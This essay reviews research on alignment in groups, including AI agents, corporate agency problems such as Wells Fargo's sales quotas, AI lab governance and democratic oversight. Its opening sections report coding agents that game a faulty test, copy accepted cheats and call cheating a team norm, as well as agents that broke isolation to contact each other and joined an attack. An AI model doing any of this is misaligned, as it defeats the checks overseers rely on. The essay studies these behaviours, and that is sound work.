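Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens in a group of agents that all start out alike when one misbehaves and the others can see it. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

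In teams, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammates' work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. With this sentence, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Without it, team members who had not yet seen any work cheated in 4 of 68. So the first-round cheating came from the wording rather than from being in a team.

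Seeing other agents' work had a much larger effect. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid thinks agents treat acceptance as permission. They may also copy a cheat because it shows them how to pass a test that all the honest solutions fail, which would help explain why rejected cheats spread too.

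The cheating did not always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again when they moved to a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one). But if a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure fell to 39%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' code, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the networks went on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

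Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. Testing each model alone would therefore have predicted Opus 5.5's behaviour in a team very well, but Luna's very badly.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found a much smaller average effect. They tested seven models in 420 teams, each made up of three agents and a teammate whose lines the researchers had written. The agents again had programming tasks with a faulty test, and their instructions put pressure on them by saying that three earlier attempts had failed. The scripted teammate made this much difference:

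- When it said nothing, 62.9% of the agents cheated.
- When it announced that it had cheated, and that everyone did, 66.2% cheated.
- When it said it had left the test failing and explained why, 55.7% cheated.

Most of the models' cheating rates could move in only one direction. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did and never read the message. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much easier to influence. It cheated 78.3% of the time with a silent teammate, 98.3% with a dishonest one and 45% with an honest one. Having a silent teammate made little difference compared with working alone. The message was a weaker temptation than the one in Vaid's experiments, where agents saw working code that the system had accepted.

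Agents with a dishonest teammate were more likely to cheat, and those that cheated were more likely to excuse it. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7% of those with a dishonest teammate called it normal practice, compared with 3.4% of those with a silent one. Several described cheating as a team norm, although they had only just joined the team.

A group may even reward members that cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that agents running on small open models could get stronger closed models to cheat, and that the system could then send more work to the agents that cheated. A bank makes the same mistake if it promotes the loan officers who sign the most loans without checking how they did it.

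Cheating of this kind has also spread outside such experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 incident had contacted each other although they were supposed to be isolated. It also found that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on a test.

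### From AI groups to mixed ones

Unlike a bank, these experiments had no people in them, but they are enough to refute the general rule that a model that behaves well on its own will also behave well in a group. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.6 Luna are counterexamples. The experiments also apply quite directly to any part of a mixed organisation where AI agents pass work to one another before a person sees it, as the bank's three mortgage agents do. If the document agent reports a doubt and the pricing agent doesn't pass it on, the loan officer never hears about it.

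But we can't tell from the experiments how often an organisation of people and AI agents will go wrong. A human loan officer may reject the consultancy's proposal, or may approve it as easily as the reviewing agents did. People remember past scandals and can go to prison for their part in a new one, but they also have mortgages and careers, which give them reasons to keep quiet that the agents did not have. Anthropic notes that AI agents meet each other with no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember their past behaviour.

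People may behave differently when they work with an AI system, so we also can't predict how a mixed group will behave just by combining the results for AI groups with people's known habits.

### People who leave it to the machine

The clearest evidence of this comes from experiments on cheating. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed 597 participants ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for every point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple computer program, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

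| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Chose the number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Picked a set of honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest examples | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

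In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

The program had no aims of its own and only followed its settings. The people came from the same population as those who reported the rolls themselves, almost all of whom were honest. Yet with the dial, a large majority of the pairs cheated. Köbis and colleagues think this is because people don't like to see themselves as dishonest, and a vague instruction lets them profit from a lie without explicitly asking for one. Similarly, a bank manager who would never tell a loan officer to overcharge a confused widow might still set the pricing agent's target to "maximise margin".

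The 15% figure may exaggerate the difference. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone who moved it a single notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers that people or programs reported.

Because people now mostly instruct AI systems in ordinary language, Köbis and colleagues asked another 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for an AI model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for at least some cheating. There was no clear evidence that people asked the AI to cheat more than the human. In a similar game about paying tax, where undeclared income meant a smaller donation to the Red Cross, people asked the AI to cheat slightly more. On average, they wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85% for a human agent.

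When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, human agents obeyed in only about 25% to 40% of cases, although they lost money by refusing. The AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) obeyed in about 60% of cases in the tax game and about 95% in the die game. These models are all old by now, and newer ones may refuse more often. Opus 5.5's behaviour in the programming experiments suggests that some do. But better models would not necessarily change what people did with the dial, since that experiment didn't involve a language model.

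People can also get a dishonest agent by choosing one. In another study, participants saw agents' past reports and picked an agent to work for them. They preferred dishonest agents, and chose completely dishonest machines more often than completely dishonest humans. Companies that buy software based on its past results may also choose dishonest software without meaning to.

However, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people less selfish in a game where members of a group must contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a loss for everyone. The effect of delegation may depend on whether the people delegating share in the damage. Köbis and colleagues also studied only one person and one agent at a time. They left teams of several people and machines, whose members might collude, to future research.

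### Does it help to have a person check?

Many organisations that use AI rely on a person to make the final decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI system gave advice and a person decided.

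Combinations of people and AI systems did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working without AI, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The results were worst when people had to choose between fixed options, as a loan officer does. When they had to create something, such as a text or picture, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though this could have been chance.

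It also mattered a lot who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI system, working together beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One group of researchers tested both situations with the same design and equally accurate AI systems:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |
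| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI system, and that people who are bad at it sometimes overrule good advice or accept bad advice. If they are right, human review may have become less useful for accuracy since 2023, because AI systems now outperform people at more tasks.

These experiments measured performance, not alignment. A loan officer who makes the bank's default estimates slightly less accurate may still be worth having if they stop the bank from cheating its customers. But the results are a warning for anyone who relies on such an officer, because the officer has to recognise a harmful decision to stop it, and people who can't tell the AI system's good advice from its bad advice are poorly placed to do that.

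The officer also has to feel responsible for the outcome. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) tests the hypothesis that people take more of the blame for a bad result when their partner is an AI system than when it is a colleague. One might instead expect people to leave responsibility to the machine, since the reviewing agents in the software team behaved as if ethics were somebody else's job. Participants imagined assessing loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague, then rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. Even an officer who accepts all the blame needs enough time and information to find the mistake.

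People may also get better at working with AI if they can find out when it was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each decision. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice and no such feedback, so participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI system.

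Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI system explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, human-AI combinations did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI system alone. With both, they did about 0.3 better, though the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Explanations may make bad advice more persuasive unless people can check how often the advice is right. Berger and colleagues caution that none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

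Loan officers get unusually poor feedback. They may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and they never learn whether an applicant they turned away would have repaid. An officer could work beside the bank's agent for estimating defaults for an entire career without finding out which of its refusals were mistakes.

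## What do corporations show?

People were trying to make companies serve their owners long before anyone had to align an AI system. In 1776 Adam Smith wrote that the directors of joint-stock companies manage other people's money, so nobody should expect them to watch it as anxiously as partners watch their own. He concluded that negligence and waste would always prevail in such companies. Yet shareholder-owned companies now run much of the world's business, so either Smith was too pessimistic or owners have found ways to live with the problem.

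### What it costs to delegate

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, began with Smith's warning. They define an agency relationship as a contract in which one or more principals engage someone else, the agent, to act for them and make some of the decisions. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling divided the resulting agency costs into three parts:

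- Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and controlling the agent. A bank's owners may pay for inspections, for example, or set budgets and lending rules.
- Bonding costs are what the agent spends to reassure the principal. A manager might promise to compensate the owners for certain losses.
- The residual loss is what the principal loses anyway, because the agent's decisions still differ from the best ones. Even a closely watched manager may open a branch that brings more prestige than profit.

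Managers often choose to be monitored. Suppose a founder who owns all of a bank is considering a lavish office that costs $100,000 but is worth only $60,000 to the founder. The founder won't buy it. After selling half the shares, the founder would bear only $50,000 of the cost and so would buy the office. But investors who expect this kind of spending will pay less for the shares, so the founder can get a better price by hiring an independent auditor and accepting limits on spending. Jensen and Meckling used this reasoning to explain why managers voluntarily publish accounts and hire auditors.

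They also argued that a firm can be run efficiently even if its manager doesn't make it as valuable as possible. If another inspector would cost $200,000 a year and prevent $50,000 of waste, the owners are better off accepting the waste. By this standard, perfect alignment is the wrong target for a composite. LaCroix points out that good intentions wouldn't guarantee perfect alignment anyway, because agents can fail principals whose aims they fully share. A manager who wants exactly what the owners want may still make the wrong loans if the owners know something the manager doesn't.

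### Five remedies and how managers get round them

Owners have a board of directors to check the managers. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that large corporations, partnerships and nonprofits all control agency problems in much the same way, by having some people propose and carry out decisions while others approve and monitor them. But directors work part-time and get most of their information from the managers, so a manager who wants a plan approved can leave out the bad news.

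Owners can also pay managers partly in shares or in stock options, which give the holder the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Managers then gain when the owners do. But a manager can temporarily raise the share price by hiding losses or cutting spending that would have paid off later, and sell before anyone notices.

An outside auditor makes losses harder to hide by checking the accounts against a set of rules. Managers can respond with transactions that follow the rules but still mislead readers. The company also pays its own auditor, so an auditor who objects too often may lose the client.

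If managers run a company badly enough, its share price falls, and an outsider can buy control cheaply, replace them and profit from the recovery. Managers can defend against this with a staggered board. Typically only a third of its directors face election each year, so a buyer must win two annual elections to replace most of them. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, this defence was once popular, but major American companies have largely gone back to electing all directors every year.

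Courts and regulators can make a company pay for the harm it does, but shareholders bear most of the cost of a fine, and the responsible managers may have collected their bonuses and left before the company pays it. Managers can also set targets that their staff can meet only by cheating, and then blame the staff.

### When only part of the job is measured

Even an accurate measure can do harm if it covers only part of the work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of what was on the test.

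In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. The worker enjoys working up to a point, so does some work even without a bonus, and finds an hour of any task equally tiring. Suppose an employee at a bank branch is happy to work eight hours a day, split between selling accounts, which the bank can count, and finding out what customers need, which it can't. Let the value of the day's work be the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other.

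With a fixed wage, the employee doesn't mind how the day is divided and will follow the manager's request to spend four hours on each task. The value is 4 × 4 = 16. If the bank adds a small bonus for each account sold, selling pays more than listening, so the employee sells all day. Even if the employee works ten hours to earn more bonuses, the value is 10 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that whenever the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is zero, even if the worker doesn't mind an uncertain income.

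They also derived a formula for less extreme cases, in which more time on one task reduces the other without eliminating it. In simplified notation, the best bonus is

(m − d × u) / (1 + k)

where m is the value of an extra hour of measured work, u is the value of an hour of unmeasured work, and d is how many hours of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra measured hour. The term k is larger when the measure is unreliable and the worker dislikes risk. Suppose an extra hour of selling is worth $50 to the bank but displaces half an hour of advice worth $120 an hour. Then m − d × u is 50 − 60, or −$10, so the bank should discourage selling, although selling is valuable and easy to count.

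Bonuses can still make sense. If doing one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the best bonus is higher than it would be for the measured task alone. A fixed wage works only if people will do a reasonable job without a bonus. Employers can also check quality, or give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another.

Another solution, used by fast-food chains, is to give strong sales incentives to people who also bear the loss if they ruin an outlet's reputation. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchisees, who run their own outlets, paid at most 10% of their sales to the chain, while managers of chain-owned outlets typically got no bonus for sales or profit. An employed manager with a franchisee's incentives might ruin the outlet's reputation and move on.

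### Wells Fargo's sales quotas

The American bank Wells Fargo made the mistake that Holmstrom and Milgrom had described. From 1998 it increasingly emphasized cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers. It regularly published the number of products per household and told investors that growth in this number proved the strategy was working. Cross-selling also affected some executives' pay, according to facts the bank admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Deferred Prosecution Agreement*.

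By about 2010, people in various parts of the retail division thought the sales targets were far too high to meet with products that customers wanted. Managers responded by putting more pressure on their staff. Thousands of employees then cheated, for example by forging signatures and opening accounts in customers' names. When the bank gave credit only for accounts with money in them, employees moved customers' money into the new accounts. When it rewarded them for signing customers up to online banking, which required an active debit card, they ordered cards and made up the PINs. The bank wanted sales to grow every year and rarely subtracted the false ones before setting the next target, so each year's cheating made the following year's target harder to reach honestly.

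The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016) gives the results of the bank's own analysis for May 2011 to July 2015:

| | Possibly without the customer's consent | Fees charged |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit accounts | 1,534,280 | About $2 million, on roughly 85,000 accounts |
| Credit card applications | 565,443 | $403,145, on roughly 14,000 accounts |

Some of these customers may have agreed, but the figures cover only about four of the 14 years of cheating. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation between 2011 and 2016 and dismissed over 5,300. Almost all of those who were dismissed or resigned worked in the branches.

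The penalties were much larger than the fees. In 2016 the bank agreed to pay $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2016), $35 million to another federal regulator and $50 million to Los Angeles. In 2020 it paid another $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations (U.S. Department of Justice, *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*). Prosecutors agreed not to bring charges if the bank met certain conditions for three years. The Federal Reserve (2025) also restricted the bank's growth in 2018, and lifted the restriction in June 2025 after the bank had improved its governance and risk management.

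Wells Fargo had warning signs for years. Its *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), published by the bank's independent directors, found that the share of new accounts in which customers had deposited more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Regional leaders told the head of the retail division that the sales targets were too high. She and her risk officer kept the number of dismissals from the board, which learned it only when regulators announced the 2016 settlements. The chief executive, who admired her work, believed that a few bad employees were to blame.

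The directors had a reason to present themselves as victims, since they were supposed to supervise the bank. But the bank also admitted to prosecutors that leaders of the division had misled the board and given a regulator information that played down the problem. The directors dismissed five senior executives of the division and took back or cut more than $180 million in pay. The bank abolished the sales targets in its branches.

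Employees who had cheated blamed pressure from their managers more often than they blamed the bonuses. This still fits the multitask model fairly well, because a threat to dismiss people who sell too little encourages selling, as a bonus does. But the workers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's basic model only neglect the unmeasured task, whereas Wells Fargo's employees also faked the measured one. A bank therefore can't solve the problem by choosing a more reliable measure of sales unless it can also keep its staff from tampering with that measure.

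### Failing the owners and failing everyone else

Wells Fargo's sales targets harmed its owners as well as its customers, although people often describe the company as having put profit before its customers. Customers paid fees for accounts they had never requested, and some ended up with worse credit ratings. After the 2016 settlements, three sharp falls in the share price reduced the value of the company by about $7.8 billion. Managers who cared only about the owners' long-term wealth would have abandoned the targets years earlier.

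Other companies harm people while serving their owners well. *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly, 2023) gives the example of Purdue Pharma, which marketed the painkiller OxyContin as non-addictive and successfully lobbied regulators to limit the warnings doctors received. Purdue eventually faced consequences, but most of the damage had been done by then. As long as the strategy made money, this was a failure of social alignment, and closer supervision by the owners would not have helped the patients.

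People choose the wrong remedy when they confuse managers failing owners with companies harming other people. Stock options, takeovers and audits for investors all protect owners from managers. If a bank can raise its share price by overcharging confused borrowers, stock options reward the manager for doing it, and a manager who refuses may lose the job in a takeover. Fines and lawsuits instead make harm to other people expensive for the owners.

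A manager can also fail the owners for other people's benefit, for example by secretly turning down loans that are profitable and legal but bad for the borrowers. Many people would approve, but the manager would still be substituting their own aims for the owners'. Companies face this problem when they decide how much freedom to give employees, as AI developers do when they decide which orders a model should refuse.

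### Are corporations already misaligned optimisers?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system that runs a factory and is told to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over the world's resources and eventually treats people as an obstacle. The science fiction writer Charlie Stross has described corporations as "slow AIs", and O'Reilly argues that they are paperclip maximisers that maximise profit and shareholder value instead of paperclips. His evidence includes fossil fuel companies that deny climate change, drug companies that push opioids and food companies that encourage obesity.

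Unlike the factory, a corporation has people in charge, but O'Reilly argues that their stock options give them the same goal as the machine they are supposed to restrain. He expects AI systems to inherit the aims of the corporations that build them, and sees little hope of building AI that serves people unless those aims change.

Jensen and Meckling would reject the comparison. They saw a firm as a legal fiction that connects many contracts between people with conflicting aims. Its behaviour is the outcome of all those contracts, much as a market's behaviour is the outcome of many trades. Nobody thinks the wheat market has intentions, so they considered it a mistake to ask what a firm's objective should be. This objection doesn't refute O'Reilly's examples, since a market can also produce terrible results that nobody intended. But it suggests looking for the contract or rule that causes the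 harm, such as a sales target, before trying to change what "the company" wants.

Corporations are also poor at maximising profit. Wells Fargo lost billions of dollars pursuing a number in its annual report. Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote their paper partly to explain why so many employees get fixed wages and incentives inside companies are so weak. If a bank pays most of its employees the same whether or not it has a good year, it can't be pushing all of them very hard towards one goal.

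Many people would go further and say that corporations serve a wide range of interests tolerably well. Competition forces a company to offer customers something they will pay for and workers a wage they will accept. The law forbids many ways of making money at other people's expense. And most employees bring a conscience to work. The Wells Fargo case supports part of this reply. Even in 2012, customers seem to have put money into most of their new accounts, although some of those deposits were fake. Junior employees complained, regional leaders objected, and the Los Angeles city attorney sued. The bank eventually refunded fees, replaced its leaders and dropped the targets.

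But these protections were slow. The bank first dismissed a group of employees for this kind of cheating in 2002, and in 2004 an internal investigator called it a "growing plague". Senior executives overruled the people who objected. Sales-related complaints and dismissals peaked in late 2013, when a newspaper revealed the cheating in Los Angeles, and fell after the bank gave the problem more attention. Competition did not clearly help either, since the bank advertised its cross-selling to investors as an advantage over its rivals.

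The protections also depend on people noticing the harm and being able to respond. A customer can see an unexpected account on a bank statement, complain and move to another bank. Someone who takes a painkiller on a doctor's advice may not know that it is addictive until it is too late. People who will live with the effects of climate change can't withdraw their business from an oil company today. O'Reilly's examples come mostly from markets like the last two, so they are good evidence of what corporations do when the people they harm can't respond, but not of what corporations do in general.

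### The companies that build AI

Some AI developers have tried to avoid these problems by giving control to people who are not supposed to care about profit. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity. It later set up a company to raise money from investors, but limited their profits and left the nonprofit's board in charge.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. One can read this as commercial interests overriding the mission, or as employees correcting a decision that the board had barely explained. Either way, the board had the legal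 power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last, because the employees could go elsewhere.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance the owners' financial interests against a stated public purpose. According to *領航者經營思維／美AI雙雄布局上市 商業與安全拉鋸*, a September 2026 column in the Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網, the foundation appoints the company's directors through a special class of shares, so it would keep this power even if it sold its stake of about 26%. It also has special authority over safety and security decisions, but the company's charter does not define which decisions those are.

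The *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, found in October 2026 that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The second of the two who did not, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general. This overlap removes much of the separation that Fama and Jensen considered important, because most of the people meant to check the company's decisions also help make them.

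The foundation also has a financial interest in the company's success. Its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation can spend this wealth on its mission, so it has a respectable reason to want the company to grow. But slowing the company down for safety would shrink the foundation's own resources, much as a manager with stock options loses money by restraining a profitable business.

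Anthropic has tried to avoid this conflict. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. In October 2026 Anthropic filed plans to sell shares to the public, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out how the main classes of shares would divide control:

| Shares | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
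| Class F | A company controlled by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Class A | Public investors | One vote per share |

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company warns investors in its filing that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. Once most of the founders have left, it will adopt a staggered board. The design gives investors little power to push the company towards short-term profit, but also little power to remove founders who turn out to be wrong, so the public depends even more on the trust.

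The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves and would have to elect directors willing to do so. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors in early October, but one of those four seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with Amodei entitled to break ties. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thought the trust still looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its newest trustee, the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

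The trustees get more information than many boards. The Taiwanese column, citing the Financial Times, reports that they meet every week and that Anthropic has to tell them in advance about major steps such as releasing a new model. The column also cites a person familiar with the trust's workings, who said the trust had not yet set any red lines or made a major choice between profit and the mission. Another person, who knows OpenAI's structure, said that shareholders with 85% of the votes could remove Anthropic's trustees, though this threshold may change when the company goes public.

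## What do governments show?

People have been trying to align governments for far longer than they have corporations, and governments are harder to align. A customer cheated by a bank can switch banks or sue, but few people can move to another country, and the police and courts that might restrain a government are part of it. A government also makes the laws that bind it. While a bank's owners mostly agree that they want to make money, a government answers to millions of people who want different things, and combining their votes may not produce a consistent set of preferences.

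Ministers run a democratic government, but the citizens are its principal and also most of the people it affects. A department that does exactly what its minister wants may therefore still be misaligned.

Madison wrote *Federalist No. 51* in 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to accept the proposed US Constitution. He argued that a government must be strong enough to control the people it governs, and that something must then "oblige it to control itself". These two aims conflict, because an army that can put down a rebellion can also stage a coup.

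Madison wrote in *Federalist 51* that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary", so he did not expect good rulers to solve this. He called dependence on the people the primary control on government, but thought experience had shown it was not enough. He also wanted to divide power among several offices and give the holders of each selfish reasons to resist the others. The bank that requires two signatures on every loan needs at least one honest officer, but Madison hoped the right structure could produce good government even from people who were all ambitious.

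### How citizens hold a government to account

Suppose a government's benefits office rejects one in ten valid claims. Citizens have several ways to stop this, but each depends on somebody noticing the errors.

Voters can punish the government for the mistakes at the next election, but only if they know about them, know which minister was responsible, and care more about them than about taxes, hospitals and everything else they are voting on. If the claimants are few or unpopular, the minister may even win votes by being hard on them.

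The legislature can cut the office's budget or change the law it works under. To do either, legislators need to know what the office is doing and have their own reasons to object. Madison assumed they would want to defend the legislature, but members whose party is in government may gain more by protecting the minister. In parliamentary systems such as Australia's, ministers usually lead the majority in the lower house, so the chamber that is supposed to check them normally supports them.

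A court can order the office to pay, but only if a claimant sues. Suing takes time, money and enough information about the decision to show what was wrong with it. The office can also avoid a ruling by paying that one claimant and treating everyone else as before.

A newspaper doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit, though it needs claimants or officials who are willing to talk, and preferably documents to support them. It can tell the whole country within a day, but it can't make the office pay anyone. A government that controls newspapers or frightens their sources can block the story.

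Legislators, or watchdogs they set up, can supervise the office directly. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways to do this. In "police patrols", inspectors routinely examine some of an agency's work. With "fire alarms", legislators rely on citizens, journalists and interest groups to complain. They argued that the US Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, which take less of its time and point it to problems voters care about. They were responding to critics who had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it did little patrolling.

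Patrols can find mistakes that nobody has complained about, but they are expensive and may miss rare ones. If 1% of an office's files contain a serious error, a random sample of 100 files has more than a one-in-three chance of including none of them. Inspectors also depend on the agency to give them honest records. Fire alarms depend on victims to complain, and people who believe a letter wrongly telling them that they don't qualify won't do so. An office with few complaints may therefore be treating people well, or it may be misleading them successfully.

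These controls rely on much of the same information, so they are less separate than they look. If the office hides its rule for rejecting people, it may mislead voters, legislators, judges, reporters and inspectors all at once.

### The state as a model for AI

Elsner's *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (2024) argues that states are already something like a superintelligence, because they combine many different minds to achieve things that no individual could. Elsner thinks the best candidates for a practical superintelligence are also systems of many agents. People who worry about superintelligence often assume that nothing like it has ever existed, so they try to predict its behaviour from first principles.

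Elsner argues that states also have some of the problems that AI researchers expect in AI systems, including the principal-agent problem and instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence means that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. For example, a government that wants to spread a religion and one that wants to protect its farmers both need taxes and an army.

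If the problems are similar, political philosophy may offer solutions. Elsner suggests checks and balances, along with legitimacy as the philosopher Hannah Arendt understood it. Arendt thought that a government's power rests on people's willingness to support it, so rulers whom nobody will obey have little power. Under both, the preferences of the people who make up a state limit what it can do. Elsner warns that computers could weaken this limit by reducing the number of people involved in a state's decisions. States also contribute to the danger directly, because competition between them is one reason they develop dangerous AI.

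The comparison with governments suits groups of humans and AI systems better than it suits a single AI model, which has no constituents who might refuse to cooperate. It also assumes some parity, since *Federalist 51* is about people restraining other people of roughly equal ability. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), the usual controls work when the difference in ability is small enough for overseers to evaluate what they see. The paper's analysis of a superintelligent authority also assumes that the AI system tries to carry out its mandate. If it does not, the framework for governing it is moot. Good government is therefore no substitute for aligning a very capable AI system, and states are an encouraging model only to the extent that their own controls work.

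### Does policy follow what people want?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) ran the best-known test for the United States. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed policy change, and estimated support for the change among people at the 50th percentile of income ("average citizens") and at the 90th ("economic elites"). They also recorded which side interest groups took and whether the change happened within four years, which it did in 588 cases.

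Bashir (2015) reproduces their main estimates. A higher number means that support from that group goes with a greater chance of change.

| Whose preferences | Considered alone | All three considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no influence of their own, and several newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy.

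Bashir doubted that the method could support this conclusion. Average citizens and elites mostly wanted the same things, so it is hard to tell which group the government was following. The correlation between their preferences was 0.94, where 1 would mean that their support always rose and fell together, and it was still 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for errors in the surveys. Bashir generated artificial data in which average citizens had slightly more than half as much influence as elites, and analysed it in a similar way. In more than 20% of trials, the estimated influence of average citizens was essentially zero.

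In the real data, the two groups took opposite sides on 185 proposals, and average citizens got their way on 47% of them. This refutes the popular claim that the rich almost always win. But it is weaker evidence that politicians listen to average citizens, because average citizens were more likely than the rich to oppose change in these disputes, and most proposals fail anyway. They would have won some of the time even if politicians had ignored them.

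Another dispute was over whether it matters why people get what they want. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), found that policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015), replied that ordinary citizens often win only because richer people happen to agree with them. Gilens also calculated that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle*, pointed out that this figure came from 5.1% of the data. If the middle class had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 outcomes would have been different between 1981 and 2004.

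If alignment means how well a government's actions serve its citizens, a government that serves them by coincidence is aligned with them for now. But they can't count on that continuing, just as borrowers can't count on a bank that treats them honestly only while honesty is profitable.

In earlier work, Gilens had tried to separate the groups by looking only at policies on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research*, argues that this produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. Here is an example with invented numbers:

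| Policy | Low-income support | Affluent support | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 70% | 36% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 27% |
| D | 80% | 50% | 33% |

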